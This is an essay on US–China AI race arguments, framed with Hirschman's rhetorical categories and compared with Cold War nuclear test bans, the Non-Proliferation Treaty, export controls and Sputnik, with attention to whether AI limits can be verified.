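| China will not comply | Futility | China would break the limit even if the United States kept it |
| We cannot verify compliance | Futility | No useful limit can be checked by means both sides would accept |
| Rules hand China the lead | Jeopardy | The rules cause enough delay to change who leads, and the lead is worth more than the harm they prevent |
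| Restraint leaves dangerous AI to less careful builders | Perversity | A rival is close enough to build it and would take fewer precautions |

Opponents used the jeopardy argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to the perversity argument when he responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for international cooperation on AI rules. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

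Classifying an argument in one of these categories doesn't refute it, since some reforms do fail or backfire. Hirschman also found stock arguments among reformers, including the claim that only their reform can prevent an imminent disaster, which is the urgency argument for regulation. He wanted both sides to compare the risks of acting with the risks of doing nothing. A warning about China or about catastrophe covers only one side of that comparison.

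The claim that a rule would change nothing (futility) contradicts the claim that it would make the country lose its lead (jeopardy). Hirschman noticed that opponents of reform often used incompatible arguments anyway. A listener who hears both claims should ask exactly what would change and what would stay the same.

A speaker can consistently argue that a rule would be futile and that it would slow developers down, provided the two claims apply to different countries. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of large models, the United States complies and loses six months, and China secretly carries on. The agreement has then delayed the United States without reducing the danger from Chinese AI. A purely domestic rule can have a similar result if it requires a lot of paperwork that makes no model safer. The claims contradict each other only when someone says both that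 American developers would evade a rule and that the same rule would hold them back.

### Trust and verification

David Sacks combined the two arguments on Fox News in September 2026. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, and he urged Americans not to "hand the whole ball game to China." He also said that Beijing had "already rejected" a slowdown and that an AI agreement, unlike Soviet nuclear commitments, would be impossible to check. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports his remarks, which came shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi.

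His position is consistent, because he expects America to keep a promise that China would break. It is also a reasonable objection to a broad agreement, because a country that complies alone takes a large risk if nobody can detect cheating. The trust threshold in the previous section is how confident that country would need to be that its rival would comply.

The comparison with the Cold War is weaker. Coe and Vaynman found that most American–Soviet agreements covered arms that each side could monitor on its own. To rule out every AI agreement, Sacks would have to show that no useful limit can be monitored this way.

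The best reply to Sacks from those who propose narrow limits is a ban on superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to help verify. If the ban limited computing power, the limit would have to be low enough to prevent superintelligence but high enough to allow ordinary AI, and it would have to change as algorithms improved.

Others avoid the problem by asking for less. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that Trump and Xi only needed to acknowledge the risks to both countries. An acknowledgement wouldn't require verification or require either side to give up its lead, but it isn't a binding commitment. Amodei called a speed limit on AI progress a long-term aim and thought it would be very difficult. Neither explains in the article how the United States would check on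 China.

Signals from China about AI restraint have been mixed. The foreign ministry attacked Amodei's September essay, which called for a slower pace of development, as "fearmongering", but Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should expand their dialogue on AI. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies.

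Such a post may be a bargaining position or an excuse. But if it reflects official thinking, American officials who reject domestic rules because they expect China to refuse to negotiate are helping to cause that refusal. Congress could repeal a domestic testing law if China failed to respond, so passing one would be a fairly low-risk way to find out whether China would.

The futility argument applies only to rules whose benefits depend on what China does, and the benefits of many domestic rules don't. A test of whether an American model can help someone build a biological weapon protects people from that model even if China doesn't run the same test. Sacks would have to use the jeopardy argument to oppose such a test.

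*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did, which would mean that American restraint can't influence China. But if Beijing is responding to American progress, as Washington responded to Kimi K3, then its choice depends partly on what American developers do, and the claim is false.

### What a rule would cost the leader

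Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts the jeopardy argument's premise that AI matters for national security and asks whether removing safety rules would make a country more secure. Removing them would help only if a faster country could keep its lead, the rules substantially slowed its developers, and the extra speed added more security than the loss of safeguards took away.

According to Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field that Abiri cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that the most popular model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that the contest has no finish line and that competitors quickly copy one another's knowledge. If they are right, a country that gives up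 safety rules for speed gains an advantage that will soon disappear.

A supporter of racing could answer that a small gap leaves less time to waste, because a three-month delay would erase a three-month lead. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether the race has a single prize, as the game-theory models assume. If the leader was about to use AI to build much better AI, three months might decide the race.

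The two sides therefore disagree about whether such a threshold exists, and benchmark scores can't resolve that disagreement. As Kimi K3's uneven early results illustrate, the scores can't even show how far apart two countries are at every task.

The evidence on delay is thinner. Much of the research that Abiri draws on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. Findings about industries such as carmaking may not apply to AI developers, and the length of any delay depends on the rule. A 30-day test before release delays a product by at most a month, and the developer can work on its next model in the meantime. A licensing requirement with no deadline for a decision could delay it indefinitely. Anyone who claims that "regulation" would lose the race should specify the rule and how long it would delay a release.

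Chinese developers also face regulation. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, require security assessments and the registration of algorithms. But the final version dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, and Reuters attributed the softening to Beijing's wish to support the industry. Abiri sees a similar sacrifice of regulation to competition in China, but concedes that outsiders must infer the motives from public statements.

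The perversity argument is stronger when a less careful rival is close behind. If a safety rule stopped a careful company from releasing a capability and an unsafe company then released it, the public would be worse off. A government can reduce this risk by testing every model sold in its market, including foreign ones, although it can't easily keep people from downloading an open-weight model.

Abiri makes a perversity argument against deregulation. He argues that a country that removes safeguards for the sake of security will become less secure, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, then through easier access to biological weapons, and eventually through AI that nobody controls. This is a prediction, as is the claim that rules will let China win, and both need the same kind of evidence.

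### Who promotes the race story

Abiri also documents how companies and politicians use the race as an argument. He draws on executive orders, speeches, congressional hearings and companies' March 2025 comments to the White House on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state rules could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law overriding state laws on frontier models. Abiri concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation for both parties.

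These documents are good evidence of what companies asked for but weaker evidence that the argument worked, because Abiri chose examples to trace a pattern and did not compare successful campaigns with failed ones. One of his own examples is a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned of losing to China. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, but Congress did not enact it.

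In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage a fiction that could become self-fulfilling. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, yet almost all promotion of the strong version of the race idea comes from the West, often from people who would profit from it. It adds that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

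*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines the technology industry's use of this argument. The article in Transformer, by one of the co-authors, draws on the paper and traces the argument from 2017 through advertisements, hearings, essays and policy submissions. In 2017, for example, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

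The race with China has also been used to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Biden officials used the race to justify containment, and Trump officials used it to justify spreading American technology as widely as possible. Knowing that an official believes in the race is therefore not enough to predict which policy the official will choose.

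The account warrants some caution. Transformer's editor is another of the paper's co-authors, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, appears in the story under its former name, Open Philanthropy, as a backer of organisations that influenced Biden's policy. The article discloses the funding. The paper's approach also does not establish cause. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 after the warnings about China, but in his veto message he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size instead of by the risks of their use.

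### The case that the race is real

A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early about race rhetoric but acknowledged that the rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy. In 2017, China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. A year later, Xi told the Politburo to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI.

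The remaining dispute is whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first to dominate other countries. Its main national plan for AI mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on using AI across the economy. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also judge that China does not yet appear set on such a race. This is reasonable evidence about public policy, but a secret programme would not appear in a published plan, and a dramatic American demonstration could change Beijing's aims. Several British experts, in an essay collection covered by Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, argue that even inaccurate talk of a race can be self-fulfilling.

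Some people who see AI development as a race want to win it partly for the sake of safety. A developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to test an AI system without losing its place, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Amodei combined the two aims in his September essay. He wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions to slow China, and to cooperate with China to slow AI development worldwide.

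This is a better argument than the claim that America must win, but it works only if the leader uses its advantage to improve safety. An official who opposes both a slowdown and mandatory testing hasn't explained how the lead would make anyone safer. Efforts to preserve the lead may also reduce the trust that a later agreement needs. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race anyway, and that trying to win could cause a war or the loss of control over AI.

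Belief in an AI race has not always prevented binding rules. The news outlet Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had brought every private conversation about AI back to beating China. But the same administration had ordered AI companies to report basic safety information to the government.

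## Nuclear tests and the agreements that followed, 1945 to 1978

Cold War governments also believed they were in a race, yet they signed several binding agreements. The period from 1945 to 1978 includes seven cases of a striking demonstration and what followed, and declassified documents record what American officials said privately about several of them. The first two demonstrations led to no limits.

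### The American monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States demonstrated the atomic bomb by destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and for the next four years no other country had one. The historian David Holloway, in *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, says that Stalin and the Soviet leadership saw the bombing of Hiroshima as directed against the Soviet Union. They took it as a demonstration of power, but showed no hurry to negotiate. When the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

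In early 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international agency with its own technical expertise. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they reasoned that an agency that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new threats. They relied on openness and cooperation to get countries to comply, and avoided the subject of punishment.

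Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, added specific penalties and a rule that no country could use its veto to escape them. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. The order of the steps was another obstacle, because the United States would destroy its bombs only once the new agency could ensure that nobody else could build one. The Soviet Union would have had to submit to controls first, and if the United States had then broken its word, the Soviet Union would have had no bomb to respond with. Complying alone was so dangerous that, in the trust model described earlier, Stalin would have needed to be almost certain that the United States would keep its word.

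A UN commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. This overstates how close he was, since the first Soviet test was more than two and a half years away. It is unclear whether a milder plan, such as Acheson and Lilienthal's, would have done better, because a government that believed the bomb was aimed at it had reason to reject that version too.

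### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. American instruments detected the explosion, and the test became a public demonstration only because Truman announced it on 23 September. In response, the Atomic Energy Commission (1949), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, reviewed all its work, particularly the "Super", or hydrogen bomb.

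An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium makes the explosion larger. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave such an effort a better than even chance of success within five years and expected a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. All eight members present opposed the effort. The same report called for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so they were not recommending restraint in general.

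The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted it to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. They hoped this example would help limit war, and thought America's existing bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because instruments would probably detect a test. The committee had found that only a test would show whether a design worked, so a country could hardly avoid testing.

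The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, made the arguments that prevailed. They called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not (a jeopardy argument), and said that American restraint would not stop others from building it (a futility argument). In Atomic Archive's *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission, similarly urged Truman not to unilaterally give up any weapon that an enemy would probably possess. These were strong objections to the unconditional renunciation that six members wanted, but they did not address Fermi and Rabi's proposal to tie American restraint to Soviet restraint.

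Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, about four months after announcing the Soviet test. He met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. In one account, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and replied that "we have no choice". Oxford University Press instead quotes him as saying "What the hell are we waiting for?" and says he had already decided.

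Truman also ordered a review of national strategy, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. Ranking the options as a country in a trust dilemma would, *NSC 68* stated that effectively eliminating atomic weapons would be to America's long-term advantage, but that the risk of a Soviet attack would rise greatly if Moscow got the hydrogen bomb first.

McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, re-examined Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given, building the bomb or renouncing it alone. But nobody had offered him a third option, a mutual ban on hydrogen bomb tests that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Bundy blamed secrecy, which kept the debate to a few people, and the hostility between the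 two camps. The failure of the ambitious Baruch Plan also made it harder to propose a more modest one. Oppenheimer warned a colleague that any arms-control plan less binding than the Baruch Plan would cause too much dissent within the government to win approval in time.

Waiting for a Soviet answer would probably have been safe. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York examined how the two programmes developed and judged the committee's advice basically correct. Bundy reports York's conclusion that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet hydrogen test and still caught up, and that its far larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. Bundy accepts this on technical grounds but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage.

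Stalin might well have refused. According to Amok Dispatch's summary of Holloway's book on Soviet nuclear policy, Holloway doubts that Stalin would have matched American restraint. But the United States would have given up little by making the offer, since it had no full-scale hydrogen device to test until November 1952 and could have continued its theoretical work while it waited.

### Fallout and the first moratorium

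The next demonstration came on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. It was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Radiation contributed to the death of one of the crew, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an introduction to 65 declassified documents.

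The Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that atmospheric tests harmed health, though its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. Strauss, its chairman by then, told the National Security Council (1955) that he had cut the references to genetics from a planned public statement because so little was known. President Dwight Eisenhower was interested in stopping tests, partly to improve America's image. In May 1954 he complained that everybody thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But Strauss and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

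The stalemate ended in 1958. Eisenhower's science advisers, whose influence had grown after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, made the case that a ban could be verified. In March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on Washington to follow. That summer, American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva to study whether monitors could catch violations. They concluded that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same.

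All three countries rushed through some last tests before stopping. The moratorium consisted only of voluntary pledges, but it lasted almost three years. This was one of the rare periods when each side had good reason to think its rival was complying, at least with the ban on atmospheric tests. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each would have resumed testing at once, so their restraint is modest evidence of a trust dilemma. But world opinion also favoured restraint, and whichever country tested first would have taken the blame.

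Khrushchev took that blame by resuming tests on 1 September 1961, under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests the same month. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested. The United States returned to atmospheric testing the following spring. Together, the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

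### What led to the 1963 treaty

On 5 August 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Several events contributed to it, some much more than others.

Fallout had the clearest influence on what the treaty covered. Atmospheric tests were exposing people everywhere to radiation, including citizens of the testing countries, and the treaty ended atmospheric testing by all three signatories. But nine years had passed since Bravo, so fallout alone can't explain why they agreed in 1963.

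The 50-megaton test looks much less important. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, lists it among the explosions that increased concern about testing. But both sides went on testing, and in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs still wanted "an energetic test program in all environments" to achieve or keep superiority. The United States had already suggested a ban in the same three environments in 1959, so the idea can't have come from this test. The tests of 1961 and 1962 might have made it easier for Khrushchev to stop, but we would need Soviet records to know.

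The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how quickly the two countries could come close to nuclear war. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, and its most direct result was the hotline, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed on in June 1963. Like the US–China channel for AI incidents, the hotline did not limit any technology. The crisis also made both sides more interested in a test ban, but talks on a comprehensive treaty then failed, and Khrushchev rejected a more limited one until late spring. Private messages and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June revived the negotiations. The final talks in Moscow began on 15 July and took less than a month.

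Kennedy also wanted the treaty to stop China from getting the bomb, or at least to isolate the country, and his negotiator believed that Khrushchev hoped to isolate it too. The prospect of a Chinese demonstration was therefore one reason for the treaty. The treaty didn't stop China, which refused to sign and tested a bomb in the atmosphere 14 months later.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

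Atmospheric explosions scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but monitors must detect underground explosions by their vibrations, which can resemble an earthquake's. According to the US arms control agency's history, in the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), American officials expected that seismic signals alone would leave many events unidentified. They wanted inspectors to visit a limited number of suspicious sites each year. The Soviet government claimed that each country's own instruments were sufficient.

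Detecting a vibration is easier than identifying its cause. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, the physicist James Fisk estimated a 60% to 90% chance of detecting underground explosions of one to two kilotons in the Soviet Union and China, but only a small chance of identifying large earthquakes as earthquakes. Even these estimates assumed that research under way would succeed within three years. American negotiators had also relied on data, later found to be wrong, suggesting that the Geneva experts had badly underestimated the problem.

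The two sides came close to agreeing on the number of inspections. The Americans at first wanted 20 a year and later 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. Khrushchev refused all inspections in late 1961, then suggested at the end of 1962 that he might accept 2 or 3. But he regarded the inspectors as spies, with some reason, since Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. If Moscow had let them in, Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which an inspection reveals more than whether a country is complying.

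American politics made compromise harder. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect verification system as long as it discouraged cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted one that nobody could evade. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, argued that the United States would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one. How much verification is enough therefore depends both on what the instruments can detect and on how dangerous officials think it would be to have no agreement.

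To win the Joint Chiefs' support for the treaty, Kennedy agreed to continue testing and improve monitoring. Underground tests became routine, and both superpowers kept developing new weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. At the time, one American intelligence committee thought the cost was unlikely to deter anyone, while the CIA expected the treaty to discourage most countries for political reasons.

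The treaty also weakened the campaign that had helped bring it about. The journalist I. F. Stone wrote in The New York Review of Books that people cared less about a distant holocaust than about radiation in their children's milk. By removing the harm people could see, the treaty reduced public pressure to address the larger danger of nuclear war.

### China's test and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

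China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The US government had provisionally decided against a pre-emptive strike on the Chinese programme, according to the National Security Archive. In November, President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to study how to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation told President Johnson in January 1965 that China's nuclear test had reinforced a growing belief that nuclear weapons were a mark of world leadership and that even a country with modest industry could build them. Its members feared that India or Japan would follow, and then Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and eventually Germany. They recommended a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a comprehensive test ban and American–Soviet limits on missiles.

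Johnson did not publish the Gilpatric Committee's report. Bundy had warned him in a memorandum, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about it. Time's *Nuclear Proliferation* suggested that the report was also kept secret for fear that close cooperation with Moscow would weaken the Western alliance. We therefore can't assume that the eventual treaty came from the committee's advice. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) considers the report one of the most important of its kind, but says it received little notice "and even less respect".

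The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 1 July 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear powers could keep their weapons, but promised not to help other countries acquire them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty counted any country that had tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear power. China therefore qualified for exemption from the tighter rules that its own test had prompted others to demand, though it did not join the treaty until 1992.

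American concern about the spread of nuclear weapons predated the test. Kennedy had warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and the UN General Assembly had backed an Irish proposal for an agreement in 1961. The change to explain is that the United States stopped making exceptions for its allies. Until then it had favoured the Multilateral Force, a plan for a nuclear fleet that NATO members would run together. The Soviet Union saw this plan as a way to give West Germany access to the bomb.

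*Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller, 2015) attributes the change to China's test. Opposing nuclear weapons in every country is difficult because it means pressuring friendly countries, so it makes sense only if officials think that one country's bomb will lead others to build their own. China's test raised this fear more than earlier tests had, because China was poor and no other country in its region had the bomb. A public test also threatens neighbours more clearly than a secret bomb and, unlike a secret bomb, brings prestige, strengthens the bomb's supporters in other countries and proves that the barriers can be overcome.

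Miller considers two other explanations. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers learned from France and China that allies with their own bombs become harder to control. Dane Swango, another political scientist, thinks the superpowers mainly wanted to stop West Germany and India from getting the bomb, and used universal rules to avoid singling them out. Miller's explanation best fits the timing of the American change, but this isn't decisive, because Khrushchev lost power two days before China's test and Gilpatric's committee thought the new Soviet leadership might offer an immediate opportunity to cooperate.

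US officials who feared China's bomb disagreed about how to respond. In *Blasts from the Past*, Francis Gavin considers the bomb a "far more terrifying" threat than any from Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and describes the intense debate in Washington that followed. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries that accepted the strictest limits had never tested a bomb.

### India's test and the limits on exporters

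India had refused to sign the NPT, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The test therefore revealed both India's new capability and a weakness in the exporters' rules. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days.

The main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In January 1978 they published guidelines under which a buyer had to accept inspections, promise not to use the goods for explosives and protect them from theft. They also agreed to be cautious about selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The guidelines are a political pledge that each government has to enforce through its own export laws.

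The United States went further in March 1978 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. To keep receiving American nuclear fuel and reactors, a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state had to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. This commitment was binding only on American exporters and the officials who licensed them, so India could still build bombs, although it risked losing its American supplies. The law also let the president make exceptions, and in 1980 Jimmy Carter used this power to send fuel to India's Tarapur power plant.

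India's test, like China's, led governments to adopt an existing proposal, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. Gilpatric's committee had recommended in 1965 that all potential suppliers sell nuclear materials only under adequate safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept a matching limit on themselves. In July 1978 Carter's secretary of state and arms control director called a comprehensive test ban "a central element" of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, but the negotiations produced no treaty.

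### Parity, shared danger and verification

The table lists the cases, with the lag measured from the demonstration to the signing of the binding result.

| Demonstration | First response | Binding result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bombs, August 1945 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | None | – |
| Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | American hydrogen bomb programme, January 1950 | None | – |
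| Bravo fallout, March 1954 | Official denials and public protest | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Soviet 50-megaton test, October 1961 | American atmospheric tests, spring 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 1 year 9 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Private messages, then the hotline agreement of June 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 months |
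| Chinese test, October 1964 | Gilpatric Committee, November 1964 | NPT, July 1968 | 3 years 8 months |
| Indian test, May 1974 | Canada suspends nuclear cooperation, May 1974 | US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, March 1978 | 3 years 10 months |

One explanation for the pattern is that rivals accept limits once they reach rough parity. The failure of the Baruch Plan fits this explanation, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly at the time. But in late 1949 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb, and they did not agree to ban it. In 1963 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness, yet the two countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The later agreements were openly unequal. Parity may still matter for deeper cuts, but these cases don't show that it is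 necessary for a binding limit.

Shared danger explains the agreements better. Fallout hurt the citizens of the countries that tested, and both superpowers had reason to fear a world with many more nuclear powers. But when Oppenheimer's committee warned Truman of unlimited destructive power, his government feared the Soviet Union more. Danger also did not lead to a comprehensive test ban after the Cuban missile crisis. It seems to have led to limits only where the superpowers had to give up little, either because they could continue testing underground or because the limits mainly restricted other countries.

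Verification best explains what the agreements covered. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that each side could detect from outside and allowed the ones it could not reliably identify. Under the NPT, inspectors went to countries without nuclear weapons, so the superpowers did not have to reveal military secrets. But verification explains little about the agreements' timing. In 1949, Fermi and Rabi already had a way to monitor a hydrogen bomb ban, and the superpowers could have banned atmospheric tests years before they did. Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the agreements well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used Cold War agreements to support the theory.

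All three explanations rest on a few cases that are not independent. Three of the table's rows end in the same treaty, and the Baruch Plan's failure influenced the hydrogen bomb debate. The table also leaves out less famous cases, which makes the link between tests and treaties look stronger than it was. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and neither test led to a binding agreement of its own. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, although no single demonstration prompted them to do so.

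There is also more evidence about American motives than Soviet ones, and only Soviet documents can show why Moscow rejected an American offer. Bundy studied Truman's decision because "that is where we can look", and he could not even learn from the Soviet accounts available to him when Stalin approved the hydrogen bomb. Some of Stalin's papers have since become available, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a collection that deals mostly with the last three months of 1946.

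A country could hardly trust a new hydrogen bomb without exploding one, and its rivals could detect the explosion. An AI company, by contrast, can train and test a model inside a data centre, and outsiders may learn what it can do only when the company releases or describes it. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show which models are running inside. Checking a rival's compliance with an AI agreement is therefore more like monitoring the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed than the atmospheric tests it banned.

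## Sputnik and anti-satellite weapon tests

Outsiders can watch rocket launches and track satellites, so some limits on space weapons should be easier to verify than limits on AI. But governments have agreed to few limits on space weapons. The most famous demonstration in space, the Soviet launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957, was followed by an American build-up. Commentators now call many kinds of technical surprise a "Sputnik moment", including AI releases such as Kimi K3.

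### What Sputnik revealed

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, weighed 84 kilograms and contained little more than radio transmitters. According to NASA, it had passed over the United States twice unnoticed before Radio Moscow announced it. The rocket that launched it was more alarming than the satellite because it was the same type as the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) the Soviet Union had tested in August, which was meant to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

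President Eisenhower's officials had expected a Soviet satellite launch. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council (1957) on 10 October that it had not come as a surprise. A year earlier, intelligence analysts had estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite any time after November 1957. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, said that launching the first satellite had never been a major American objective. But he also said that Soviet rocketry was even more advanced than officials had believed, so they learned something new from Sputnik.

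Arthur Larson, who ran the government's overseas information agency, wanted the United States to be first to the next breakthrough, such as a manned satellite or a flight to the Moon. Eisenhower replied that the country couldn't try to outdo the Russians in every field. He told his officials to say they had a good plan and would stick to it.

The public and Congress were harder to calm. *Star of Hope*, a history chapter, describes how Americans took Sputnik as a sign of failing schools, weak political will and a new vulnerability to surprise attack. Politicians and citizens demanded more spending on the military and on science education, according to the National Archives. In November the Soviet Union launched a much heavier satellite with a dog on board, and in December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the rocket exploded on the pad.

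Sputnik demonstrated Soviet power. The satellite harmed nobody, and few Americans thought Soviet rockets also endangered the Soviet Union. Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, warned the National Security Council that the United States might now find it harder to defend its position on disarmament at the United Nations.

### The American response

On 7 November a panel of outside experts gave Eisenhower a secret study of how the country could survive a nuclear war, known as the Gaither Report after the panel's chairman. The government had commissioned the study in April, before Sputnik's launch, as the Office of the Historian notes. The panel wanted better protection for American bombers, more offensive missiles and a nationwide programme of fallout shelters.

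The National Security Council (1957) discussed these proposals with some scepticism. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles pointed out that the Soviet Union had made its greatest territorial gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military power was at its peak. He also thought that building shelters for Americans alone would lose the country its European allies. Eisenhower wanted to avoid both panic and complacency. He never built the nationwide shelters, but he took the bombers' vulnerability seriously. The panel's director told him privately that, on one recent day, relatively few of the bombers could have taken off within the likely warning time.

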